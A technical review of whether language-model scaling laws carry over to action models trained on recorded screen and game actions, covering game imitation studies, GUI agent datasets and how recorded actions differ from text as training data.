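# Scaling laws for models that learn to use software from recorded actions

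## Scaling laws, action models and what "carrying over" would mean

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a machine-learning model's performance from its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, and the compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training). The best-known scaling laws describe language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. Scaling laws matter in practice because a developer can typically train its largest model only once, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out. The developer must choose the model's size beforehand, and a formula fitted to smaller runs is its best guide.

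Action models, which are newer than language models, take in what is on a screen and output the next user action, such as a click, a key press or a mouse movement. They learn to do this largely from recordings of people or programs using software. If action models improved with scale as regularly as language models do, a forecaster could estimate from the available recordings and compute when they will manage a given kind of computer work. Whether the regularity carries over involves several questions, and distinguishing them takes some background on both kinds of model.

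### The language-model laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The penalty at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the model's loss is the average of these penalties. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3, so a lower loss means better predictions.

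Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss falls as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, when nothing else is the bottleneck. A power law has the form y = a·x^b and is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The network's depth and width hardly mattered at a given total size.

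For compute, the usual form today is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and A and α are constants that the researcher fits to the data. E is the irreducible loss: the penalty that even a perfect predictor would pay, because the start of a sentence does not fix how it ends. Everything above E is reducible. At α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the second term by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, and so removes about 11% of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss at that rate takes about a million times the compute.

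The exponent 0.05 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, whose compute formula had no E, so in their data the 11% reduction applied to the whole loss. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give exponents of 0.155 to 0.178 for fits that include E, or a 30% to 34% reduction in the reducible loss for each tenfold increase in compute. The two results are closer than these exponents suggest. When Pearce and Song generated loss curves from a formula with E, then fitted Kaplan's form to them using Kaplan's model sizes and way of counting compute, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, nearer to Kaplan's 0.05. Comparing an action model's exponent with a language model's therefore requires knowing which formula each came from.

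### Compute-optimal training

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total compute for a model of N parameters trained on D tokens is C ≈ 6ND. If compute is fixed, a larger model trains on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal split is the choice of N and D that gives the lowest loss for a given C. Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models, estimating that with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger and trained on only 1.8 times as much data.

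Hoffmann and colleagues came to a different answer after training more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Model and data, they concluded, should grow in roughly equal proportion, which for a tenfold budget means about 3.2 times each. One of their three methods fits a formula with separate terms for the two:

L = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q

The P term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the Q term is the loss added by having finite data. Enlarging the model alone shrinks only the P term, so growing one without the other soon stops helping much. By calculus, the best N grows as C^(q/(p+q)), which is the square root of the compute budget if p and q are equal. The fitted values were p = 0.339 and q = 0.285, which gives C^0.46. The other two methods, which find the best model size for each budget directly from the training runs, gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49.

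The conflict with Kaplan came mostly from how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of the total in the small models they used. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and fitted a growth exponent for model size of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

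Other groups have replicated the equal-growth result, as Besiroglu and colleagues note in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues noticed that the model sizes in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law under three interpretations of those sizes and each time got an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio applies to ordinary web text, though. Bi and colleagues, whose work Pearce and Song discuss, found that cleaner text shifts the balance towards larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues expected "a similar trade-off" between model size and data for material other than text, but that doesn't tell us where the balance would fall for clicks and keystrokes.

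### Two families of action model

*Large Action Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts action models with language models using the example of buying a jacket. A language model can write a plan for buying one, while an action model goes to the shop's website and works through the purchase. The paper's definition also includes robots and calls to other programs, but this report is about the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus through which people operate software.

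Most current action models are adapted from existing models of another kind. A developer takes a vision-language model, which has already learned from large amounts of text and images, and trains it further on screens and actions. *UI-Oceanus* (2026) does this with the Qwen3-VL models, using data on how an interface responds when someone acts on it. Wang and colleagues began with Mistral-7B, a text model of seven billion parameters, and trained it in four stages. They first trained it on 76,672 pairs of a task and a written plan. They then trained it to imitate successful runs through tasks in Microsoft Word, drawn from a collection of 2,192 that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had produced. Next, they had the resulting model attempt tasks that GPT-4o had failed, and added 496 new successes to the training data. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score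 for what it did.

Models in the other family are trained from scratch on recorded actions, without starting from a language model. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) trained networks this way on screen images and controller inputs from people playing a video game. Early agents for phones and websites were also trained from scratch.

This difference is serious for scaling laws because curves from the two kinds of training can look alike but measure quite different things. When a model has seen only recorded actions, C and D cover all its training compute and data, as they do for text models. When a developer adapts a vision-language model, nearly everything the model knows about words and buttons came from earlier training, so a curve plotted against the number of added demonstrations covers only the last stage.

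### From a screen to an action

Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, collected 15,283 recordings of annotators doing everyday tasks on Android phones, such as "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am". The annotators operated real phones through a web page, which stored a screenshot and the details of every action. Before each action, they typed a short description of it, such as "add a new alarm" or "set the hours to 6".

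A recording of the alarm task might consist of opening the clock app, tapping the button for a new alarm, setting the hour to 6, choosing Saturday, and confirming. The whole recording, from the instruction to the last action, is called an episode. Episodes in this collection average 5.5 steps.

Behaviour cloning turns each step into a training example. The input is the instruction, the current screen (as an image, or as a text list of its buttons and fields) and the actions so far. The target is the person's next action. Suppose the person tapped the button for a new alarm in the clock app. The penalty is 0.22 if the model gave this tap a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if it gave it 0.2. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty, as in next-word prediction, so the loss of an action model is the same kind of quantity as the loss of a language model. Predicting the next screen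 from the current screen and an action is a separate task, known as forward dynamics or world modelling.

Loss is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers usually report one of two other numbers. Step accuracy is the share of single actions that the model predicts correctly on recorded episodes. Studies differ in what they count as correct. *GUI-360°* (2025), a collection of desktop tasks, breaks each step into a function (such as click), its arguments and a flag for whether the task is finished. A predicted click has to land inside the box around the right element. Li and colleagues also accept actions equivalent to the recorded one. Task success is the share of whole tasks that an agent completes when it acts in live software. In the alarm example, the agent succeeds if the phone ends up with an alarm set for Saturday at six.

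Step accuracy is easy to measure, since it needs only stored recordings, but it overstates how well a model completes whole tasks. If every step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and no mistake is recoverable, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability s^n. At 95% per step, the model completes 77% of 5-step tasks and 8% of 50-step tasks. At 99% per step, it completes 95% and 61%. A gain in step accuracy that looks modest on a chart can therefore mean a large gain in completing long tasks. Real errors are neither independent nor always final, so the formula is a rough guide to how the two measures relate, not a forecast.

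### Four tests

"The same scaling laws hold for action models" could mean any of four things. Language models supply a standard of comparison for each.

1. Does the loss follow a power law? Some of Kaplan and colleagues' trends span more than seven orders of magnitude. Over one or two, many curves look straight, so the width of the range matters as much as the closeness of the fit. The choice of axis matters too. Studies of software agents often plot accuracy against the logarithm of the amount of data and find a straight line. This is a log-linear trend, a fixed gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in data, and it has to bend before it reaches 100%. A power law in the loss levels off towards E instead. For actions E may be large, because people are hard to predict. In an example from *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), a user alternates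 between a cricket video and the charts of a machine-learning experiment. The model got the alternation right, then predicted a click on a recommended video at a point where the user went back to the charts. More compute can only do so much about that.

2. Does the fitted law predict larger runs? Hoffmann and colleagues put theirs at risk. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens of training data. The fits implied that a much smaller model with far more data would do better on the same budget, so they trained one, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. They concede that these were their only two comparable runs at that scale. A good fit is no substitute for a check of this kind. In a comparison of formulas in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla form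 fitted one set of training runs with an R² of 0.995, yet its error on the most distant extrapolation was about three times its error within the fitted range. The fitting is delicate as well. The standard procedure, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes it, searches for five constants from a grid of starting points (4,500 of them, by multiplication) and keeps the best result.

3. Does lower loss mean more completed tasks? Language-model researchers use pretraining loss as their main measure of progress. People who work on agents in games and robotics have mostly measured performance in the environment, partly because of earlier reports that the two correlate only weakly. Pearce and colleagues contest those reports, on the ground that they came from small, fixed datasets where overfitting (a model memorising its examples) confuses the comparison. The compounding arithmetic gives a separate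 reason for care. Loss is an average over all actions, and most actions in a recording may be easy, whereas a task can fail on a single hard one.

4. Do the gains reach software that the training data did not include? Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training set. The loss was higher there by a roughly constant amount and otherwise fell in step with the loss on familiar text. The equivalent for action models would be a steady gap between familiar and unfamiliar apps while performance on both improves. If the gap widens as recordings accumulate, the extra recordings are buying skill mainly in the apps that people recorded. Li and colleagues built their dataset to measure this. One set of test episodes comes from the same mix of apps and tasks as the training data, which makes it in-domain. Three out-of-domain sets use apps, tasks or whole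 categories of app that the training episodes leave out.

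## Scaling laws fitted to recordings of people and programs playing games

The experiments most similar to the language-model studies use video games. Players and game-playing programs generate billions of frames of recordings. In simple games, a trained model can also easily play hundreds of rounds, and its score is a convenient measure of how well it acts.

Games pose the same basic problem as office software. The agent sees a screen and responds with key presses, mouse movements or controller inputs, each of which changes what it sees next. But games lack several things that make office software hard. A game agent usually gets no instruction because the aim is always to play well, whereas the correct click in a spreadsheet depends on what the user asked for. A game's controls mostly stay the same throughout, while every application has its own menus. The pace also differs. Some of the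 agents below act ten or twenty times a second, while the Android tasks that Li and colleagues recorded average 5.5 steps in total. Game results can therefore show that a loss law is possible for action models, but they are weak evidence about the constants it would have for office work.

### Imitating programs that play Atari and NetHack

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) applied behaviour cloning to recordings of programs playing eight Atari games and NetHack, a dungeon game drawn in text characters that generates new levels for every playthrough. For each Atari game, the researchers trained an expert with reinforcement learning and recorded about a billion samples of its play. For NetHack, they used AutoAscend, a bot that follows hand-written rules. An existing collection held about 3 billion samples of the bot's play, and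 they ran the bot until they had 55 billion.

Tuyls and colleagues then trained models of different sizes with the same compute budget. A plot of loss against model size is U-shaped, and the bottom of the U is the compute-optimal size for that budget. They repeated this for budgets from 10^14 to 5 × 10^18 operations, with models of 1,000 to 5 million parameters for Atari and 200,000 to 200 million for NetHack. Hoffmann and colleagues used this method, among others, for text.

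The lowest loss at each compute budget followed a power law plus a constant, the same form as for language models. In NetHack, the best model size grew as C^0.61 and the number of samples as C^0.39, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 4 times larger and trains on about 2.5 times as much data. The 95% interval for the model-size exponent is 0.52 to 0.71. A second method, which fits a curved surface to all the runs at once, gave 0.59 for the same exponent.

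*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports a similar split for models that predict the movements of road users. In its fit, model size grows about 1.5 times as fast as the number of examples, with exponents of roughly 0.6 and 0.4. However, both studies leave part of the network out of the parameter count. The driving study omits the embedding layers, and the NetHack study omits every part that the researchers did not enlarge. These omissions may partly explain why both fits appear to favor larger models, as was the case for Kaplan and colleagues.

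### From loss to score, and a test of the forecasts

Nobody wants a low loss for its own sake, so Tuyls and colleagues had every model play: 100 rounds per model in Atari and at least 500 in NetHack. The average score at the best model size rose smoothly with compute, along a curve of the form

R = 1 / (a·C^(−g) + b)

where R is the score and a, b and g are fitted constants. As C grows, the first term in the denominator vanishes and the score levels off at 1/b. A formula of the same shape, with the loss in place of compute, linked score to loss in all the games, without sudden jumps. In seven of the eight Atari games, the imitators reached the expert's score. In the eighth, Space Invaders, the budgets were too small to get there.

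They then used the NetHack laws to plan three new training runs. For 40 billion samples, the law for loss gave a model size of 138 million parameters, while the law for score gave only 32 million. For 55 billion samples, the law for score gave 45 million. The 138-million-parameter model's loss almost exactly matched the forecast. The other two models scored slightly better than forecast, possibly because the researchers had switched to a better learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the parameter updates are over the course of training.

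The fitted laws for an action model did predict larger runs, but only modestly larger ones. By the 6ND rule, the three runs used about 7, 1.5 and 3 times the largest compute budget in the fit. A side experiment with reinforcement learning suggests that forecasts much further beyond the fitted range can go badly wrong. Tuyls and colleagues estimated what it would take to reach the average human score in NetHack, about 127,000. One fitting method gave a model of 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion interactions with the game, while the other gave 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion interactions.

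The best imitator scored 7,784 with one of the game's characters, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier system trained only on recordings. The recordings of the bot AutoAscend average 17,274, and the fitted curve for score levels off well below that, possibly because the models had less information than the bot. AutoAscend tracks what has happened over long stretches of play, and the loss kept falling considerably as the researchers lengthened the model's memory to 4,096 steps. Showing the model the character's inventory also helped. The floor of a fitted loss law can therefore reflect information that the demonstrator had and the model lacked, as well as the demonstrator's unpredictability.

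Tuyls and colleagues also tested the link between loss and score only in games that award points often. They left out Montezuma's Revenge because its rewards are extremely sparse. They think their results might extend to such games but don't claim that they do. Task success in office software is more like Montezuma's Revenge, because an agent that submits a form with nine of ten fields correct gets no credit.

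*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports that imitating people often takes much larger networks than imitating synthetic data, even when the input is a short list of measurements instead of an image. In its own tests on human-like data, some tasks needed models of 500 million parameters. A scaling law fitted to a bot's play may therefore underestimate the model size needed to learn from recordings of people.

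### People playing Bleeding Edge

Pearce and colleagues used recordings of people playing *Bleeding Edge*, a game in which two teams of four fight over parts of a map. The recordings contain 8.6 years of play from 60,986 matches. At ten frames a second, that is 1.63 billion pairs of a screen image and a controller input. A clean scaling study needs enough data that the models do not exhaust it. Earlier work on text had found that up to four passes over the same data do little harm, and the researchers kept within that limit.

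The models were trained on two tasks: predicting the player's next action and predicting the next screen. They received images in one of two ways. In the tokenised version, a separate network turns each image into 256 or 540 tokens, which the model reads in sequence, like words. In the other version, a small network condenses the whole image into a single list of numbers, called an embedding.

To find how the best model size grows with compute, they used two methods.

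- The frontier fit starts from one training run per model size, with each run's loss plotted against the compute spent so far. At any budget, one of the curves is lowest. The researchers collect these lowest points, plot the model sizes they belong to against compute on logarithmic axes, and draw a straight line, whose slope is the exponent. For this to work, the curves have to cross. Each small model must train until it flattens out and a larger one overtakes it.
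- The parametric fit assumes a formula, the one by Hoffmann and colleagues with separate terms for model size and data. The researchers fit its five constants to the training curves and calculate the exponent from them. The curves need not cross, so the method works on smaller budgets, but the answer depends on the formula being right.

The table gives the exponent for model size from each method. The exponent for data is one minus this, apart from rounding.

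| What the model predicts | Image input | Model sizes | Frontier fit | Parametric fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next screen | 256 tokens | 15M–206M | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Next screen | 540 tokens | 4M–206M | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Next action | 540 tokens | 2M–27M | not possible | 0.32 |
| Next action | One embedding | 2M–51M | 0.66 | 0.47 |

These exponents describe how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, not how fast the loss falls. With an exponent of 0.32, ten times the compute should go into a model about twice as large and nearly five times as much data. With an exponent of 0.66, those proportions are almost reversed. Both figures are for action prediction in the same game. The main difference is how the image enters the model, for reasons related to how little of each recording an action model has to predict. Action models evidently have no single compute-optimal ratio like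 the 20 tokens per parameter used for ordinary web text.

The two methods also give different results for the same runs. For action models with one embedding per image, the exponent for model size is 0.66 from the frontier fit and 0.47 from the parametric fit. The first means growing the model faster than the data, and the second means growing the data slightly faster. If the budget grew a thousandfold, the model would become about 95 times larger under the frontier fit and about 26 times larger under the parametric fit. Pearce and colleagues prefer the frontier fit where they can use it, because it assumes less about the curves. That is reasonable, but the gap between the two estimates is a better guide to the uncertainty than the error bar on either one.

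The exponent of 0.32 is even less certain. It rests on four model sizes, and the models above 2 million parameters were still improving when training stopped, which made the frontier fit impossible. Pearce and colleagues also report that the best model has 2 million parameters for 10^18 operations and 11 million for 10^19. That is a 5.5-fold increase, whereas an exponent of 0.32 implies about a 2.1-fold increase. The comparison is crude because there are so few sizes, but it gives some reason to doubt that the exponent is accurate to two decimal places.

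The loss curves of the models with one embedding per image followed what the paper calls "prototypical scaling laws". The pattern was less clear for models with tokenised images at these compute budgets, which were small compared with those for text models. The researchers put the limit at 2 × 10^18 operations for a 50-million-parameter model with one embedding per image, because with more training it would repeat the recordings too often. Training Gopher took about 250,000 times as many operations, by the 6ND rule.

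Only one of the four laws has been tested on a training run larger than those used to fit it. Using the recordings from a single map, Pearce and colleagues trained an 894-million-parameter model to predict the next screen from 256 tokens per image, with about ten times the compute of the runs in the fit. They compared the model with the law at the point where its loss came closest to the forecast, about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, and found that the model size and amount of data agreed well. A small gap in the loss remained, which they attributed to limited tuning of the large model. The result is encouraging for models that predict screens, but neither law for predicting people's actions has been tested this way.

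### Whether loss stands in for skill

Pearce and colleagues report loss for their *Bleeding Edge* action models, but no results from play. They justify relying on loss with the earlier Atari and NetHack experiments by Tuyls and colleagues. They took pairs of loss and score from the plots of those experiments and found correlations stronger than −0.94 in every environment they examined. This reanalysis of the same experiments adds little independent support. The demonstrators in those experiments were also skilled programs, and the models improved by growing or by training longer. The correlations therefore don't establish whether a lower loss is as valuable when it comes from another source, such as extra data of a different kind.

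*Bleeding Edge* players also differ in skill, and a model that predicted them perfectly would play no better than they do. Pearce and colleagues view a model with low loss as a better starting point for further training, but they leave open how much low loss helps on downstream tasks.

*JARVIS-VLA* (2025) offers some support for the starting-point idea. Its agent, which plays Minecraft with keyboard and mouse, starts from a vision-language model. The researchers trained this model further on vision-language tasks that contained no recorded play, saved it at several stages, and fine-tuned each saved version on the same recordings. Versions with a lower loss on the vision-language tasks completed more Minecraft tasks after fine-tuning. Using more recordings also raised the success rate. The researchers observed these trends in a single game and did not fit a law that would predict further results.

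Game results can also stay flat while imitation improves. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained a small network to play a simulated table game in which players move pegs to knock a ball into a goal. It used four amounts of synthetic play, from 80,000 to 5 million steps, and repeated the training five times for each. The network trained on the most data touched the ball more and reacted more like the expert than the one trained on the least, but its goal difference was statistically no better. This finding is limited because the network had only two layers of 64 units and did not grow with the data, so its size may have held back its play. With all four amounts of data, the network was also only about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert, which left almost nothing to gain.

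### Keyboard and mouse in more than forty games

*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and has the most computer-like controls of the game studies. The researchers collected over 8,300 hours of people playing more than forty games, from Doom and Minecraft to racing games, with key presses and mouse movements recorded 20 times a second. They trained a model called Pixels2Play from scratch on these recordings. It can press up to four keys at once, move the mouse and click, and it runs in real time on a consumer graphics card.

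For the scaling study, Yue and colleagues used a fixed set of about 7,000 hours, or 500 million frames. They trained models of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 6%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of it. Each model went through its share repeatedly until it stopped improving or began to overfit, and they recorded its lowest test loss. They asked how much adding data helps when data limits performance, whereas Pearce and colleagues kept data plentiful and asked how to split the compute. The question Yue and colleagues asked is likely to be the more practical one for recordings of office work.

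For the largest model they fitted

L(D) = 1.111 + (D_c/D)^0.2336

where D is the number of training frames and D_c is a fitted constant. With this exponent, doubling the recordings removes about 15% of the reducible part of L, and ten times the recordings remove about 42%. The other three sizes also followed power laws closely.

The L in this formula is the perplexity of the keyboard predictions, which is e raised to the power of the loss, whereas the text studies use the loss itself. A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and the fitted floor of 1.111 is close to that, probably because a player who is holding a key down is usually still holding it a twentieth of a second later. Yue and colleagues left the mouse out because some of the games do not need it, which made the mouse figures noisier. The exponent of 0.2336 therefore cannot be compared directly with the 0.285 that Hoffmann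 and colleagues found for text data. Each model's fit has three free constants and five data points, which span a 16-fold range of data. The fits are good evidence of steady improvement within that range, but nobody has yet published a test of them on a larger set of recordings.

Yue and colleagues then tested the four models, all trained on the full set of labelled recordings, in two simple games they had built for the purpose. They measured lap time in Hovercraft, and hits landed minus hits taken in Simple-FPS, a shooting game.

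| Parameters | Layers | Hovercraft lap, seconds (lower is better) | Simple-FPS score (higher is better) | Frames per second the model can process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 10 | 42 | 24 | 80 |
| 300M | 20 | 37 | 21 | 64 |
| 600M | 9 | 44 | 28 | 62 |
| 1.2B | 22 | 37 | 37 | 40 |

The largest model is best or joint best in both games, but neither game's scores improve steadily with size. The 600-million-parameter model is the slowest round the track, and the 300-million one scores worst in the shooting game. Each score is the mean of three runs, so chance may explain some of the unevenness. Depth may also explain some of the difference in lap times, since the two models with 20 or more layers both took 37 seconds per lap and the two with about ten took 42 and 44. Depth doesn't explain the shooting scores, however, and its effect can't be separated from that of size with only four models.

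Evaluators compared videos of the models playing Doom, Quake and two Roblox games from nine starting points, and preferred the 1.2-billion-parameter model overall. Yue and colleagues describe its improvement over the smaller models as generally consistent in all nine cases on the project's website. The evaluators had co-written the paper, though they did not know which model they were watching. They saw only the best of three attempts from each starting point.

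One comparison in the paper is evidence against using loss as a measure of skill. Yue and colleagues used a second model to guess the players' actions in unlabelled gameplay video, of which they had about ten times as much as their own recordings. They trained a 600-million-parameter model on the guesses and then on the real recordings. Its test loss was substantially lower than that of a model of the same size trained only on the real recordings. Its lap time was better (38 seconds against 44), but its shooting score was worse (24 against 28), and evaluators did not significantly prefer its play. Yue and colleagues suspect that it had learned movements from unrelated games that looked odd in the ones they tested. The Atari and NetHack correlations could not have shown this effect, because each model in those experiments learned from a single expert playing a single game.

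The project's early models did well on stored recordings but played badly. Part of the cause was video compression, which affected the training images but not the live ones. Training and live play also used different functions to shrink the image, though the results looked identical to the eye. The fix was to make the two functions match exactly and to distort the training images slightly so that the model would tolerate small differences. The paper also tests whether larger models attend more to the screen and less to their own previous actions. Relying too much on previous actions is a weakness peculiar to learning from recorded actions.

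### No equivalent for desktop or phone recordings

No research paper appears to have fitted a loss law of this kind to recordings of people using desktop or phone software. Developers may have such curves in-house or in their own announcements. Papers on software agents use the term "scaling" for other results. *UI-Oceanus* claims scaling laws based on log-linear trends in accuracy. *Video2GUI* (2026) plots accuracy against the amount of pretraining data but fits no loss law. In *Phi-Ground Tech Report*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on over 40 million examples to find the right place to click, and plotted the models' accuracy against the compute needed to run them. This plot helps someone choose a model to deploy, but it does not predict the effect of more training.

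The closest thing to a scaling-law fit is for models that predict screens. In *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models*, Koh, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to predict the next phone screen after an action by writing web code that draws it. They used three other models to check whether the predicted screen was consistent with the action. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version on 37,000, 77,000, 129,000 and 240,000 examples and fitted a power law, y = a·x^b, to the share of screens that passed, with an average R² of 0.948. From this fit, they project significant gains up to 3.7 million examples, the most their four source collections could supply.

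That projection reaches 15 times beyond the largest dataset they tried, based on four points that span a factor of 6.5. A rising power law in accuracy, like a log-linear trend, must also fail somewhere because it would eventually pass 100%, and the fit doesn't show where.

The shortage of recordings may be one reason nobody has published the proper experiment. The 3.7 million examples come from four existing collections of phone use, including the one by Li and colleagues. The *Bleeding Edge* recordings contain about 440 times as many frames, but even those could train only small models without repeating the data too much.

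## How recorded actions differ from text as training data

In the game experiments, loss followed scaling laws of the same form as those for text, but the exponents varied with the model's design. Which of these results might carry over to office software depends on how recorded actions differ from text as training data, and on how each difference should affect a scaling law.

A difference between recorded actions and text can change one of a scaling law's exponents, which set how fast the loss falls and how fast the best model size grows with compute. It can also change a constant, such as the irreducible loss E, or limit the range over which the law holds or there is enough data to test it. Exponents matter most for forecasts because their effect grows with every tenfold increase in compute, while a changed constant shifts the whole curve once.

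### Little feedback and coarse targets

A language model gets feedback on every token it reads, because it is trained to predict each one. Action models can get feedback on a much smaller share of their tokens. When Pearce and colleagues turned *Bleeding Edge* screens into tokens, the more detailed version had 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens for each step of play. Of these 556 tokens, a model that predicts the next screen gets feedback on the 540 image tokens (about 97%), while an action model gets feedback only on the 16 action tokens (about 3%).

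Actions are also coarser targets than image tokens. An image token is one of 4,096 possibilities and roughly represents a particular colour and texture in one patch of the screen. Some tokens may occur only in one part of a map. A player, however, may move straight ahead to escape an enemy, chase one or reach a checkpoint. The target is the same in all three situations, so the model learns little from it about how they differ.

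Pearce and colleagues imitated both features with text. They trained small models, from 4,000 to 17 million parameters, to predict the next character of Shakespeare from at most 16 characters of context. The models first got feedback at all 16 positions, then only at the last. In a third version, which kept that change, the researchers also sorted the 128 possible characters at random into two groups, and the models only had to predict the group. With both changes, the exponent for model size fell from 0.63 to 0.15. Given ten times the compute, the best model would be 1.4 times as large instead of 4.3 times, and most of the extra compute would go into more data.

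The drop of 0.48 is close to the 0.46 difference in the game, where the parametric fit gave a lower exponent for predicting actions than for predicting screens from the same tokens. But most of the Shakespeare models stopped training too early for the frontier fit, so both results depend on the assumed formula. Random groups of letters are also a crude stand-in for people's actions, which are related to the situations they are in.

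Thin feedback probably wouldn't change the exponent on its own. In the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q, getting feedback on one token in 35 is roughly like having a thirty-fifth of the data. That multiplies Q by 35^q and leaves p and q unchanged, so the best model size still grows with compute at the same rate. With the values of p and q for text, the best model would be about a fifth as large at every compute budget as it would be with feedback on every token.

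Pearce and colleagues report best model sizes that suggest a change in a constant more than a lower exponent. For predicting screens, the best model had 27 million parameters at 10^18 operations and 110 million at 10^19. The best model for predicting actions was about 14 times smaller than the screen model at the lower budget and 10 times smaller at the higher one, whereas an exponent of 0.32 implies that the gap should widen. Thin feedback probably changes a constant, and coarse targets may also change the exponent because they change what there is to learn.

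### Screens as input

How much feedback a model gets per input depends on how the screen is encoded, so training on recordings doesn't have to mean sparse feedback. When Pearce and colleagues condensed each image into a single embedding, the model read one input per action and got feedback on every input. The tokenised version processes 556 inputs to predict one action, so a model of the same size uses about 556 times as much compute per action. For a model with a million parameters, that is about a billion operations instead of two million, almost all of them used to process image tokens.

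The extra operations let the tokenised model learn a more complicated function with the same number of parameters, but the model then needs far more training before its loss flattens out. Tokenised screens therefore move the usable range towards larger budgets.

Yue and colleagues kept the token count down by shrinking each frame to 192 by 192 pixels and representing it with one token. That is enough detail to play Doom, but not to read the numbers in a spreadsheet. Standard Intelligence, which trains action models on screen video, estimates in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* that vision-language models usually need a million tokens for one minute of video at 30 frames a second. This is about 560 tokens per frame, close to the 540 in the *Bleeding Edge* experiment. The company claims that its own video encoder needs about a hundredth as many.

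The amount of detail in a screen recording also varies from one moment to the next. Standard Intelligence points out that text and real-world video carry information at a fairly even rate, but a screen recording can switch from a cursor crossing an empty desktop to someone scrolling through dense text. Any fixed number of tokens per frame is too many for the desktop or too few for the text.

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* reports a small test in which three ten-minute recordings of computer use were reduced to the frames around a click, key press or other input. This cut the video from 295 to 76 megabytes, and a vision-language model described the user's actions about as well as before. Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Suite*, argue for keeping every frame, because the cursor movements between clicks could teach a model continuous control. Both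 can be right, since describing an action takes less detail than performing it.

Hours, frames and tokens are not interchangeable measures of data. Nayak and colleagues equate the 2 million screenshots gathered for *ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) with less than 20 hours of video, assuming 30 frames a second. But a screenshot taken at each action can cover many seconds of work. The choice of unit changes only a constant in the scaling law if every recording has the same frame rate, but it makes comparisons unreliable across collections with different frame rates.

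Pearce and colleagues found that the exponent for model size also rose with the number of tokens per image. They built five image tokenisers, which produced between 16 and 256 tokens per image, and used each to train models of 80,000 to 990,000 parameters to predict the next image in recordings of people operating a robotic arm.

Pearce and colleagues found the same effect in text. Models trained on a collection of books one character at a time gave an exponent of 0.66, while models trained on the same books with GPT-2's tokens, which each combine several characters, gave 0.44. They can explain this only in part. A token that carries less information is easier to predict, so the model needs fewer parameters and fewer examples, but it isn't clear why the balance between the two should shift. A gap of about 0.22 between the exponents of a text law and an action law may therefore come from the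 encoding rather than the task.

### Copying the previous action

Suppose a player holds down one key for two seconds and then switches to another. At 20 frames a second, a model that always repeats the previous action is right on 39 frames out of 40, or 97.5% of the time, without using the screen. Its one mistake is on the frame where the player decided to do something else. At two frames a second, the same method would be right only three times in four. Repeating the previous word would be useless for predicting text, where a word seldom follows itself.

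A model trained on recorded actions can develop causal confusion, in which it predicts an action from something that accompanies it in the recordings but isn't the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) described this as a fundamental problem of learning from demonstrations. In one of its examples, a model learns to brake when it detects that the brake light is on. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focused on the copycat problem, in which the misleading cue is the previous action. According to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), networks tend to copy the previous action when scenes and actions change smoothly, as they do in video.

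Researchers have tried several ways to stop models from copying their past actions. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), a paper on automated driving, mentions hiding the vehicle's past positions in half of the training examples and penalising the model for relying on past actions. A simpler option is to leave past actions out of the input, but Yue and colleagues kept them because they made the model play more like a person, holding an action for several frames before switching. Their model copied a great deal when training data was scarce and when the main network chose the key presses directly. Adding more data and using a small separate network to work out the exact keys and mouse movements substantially reduced the copying.

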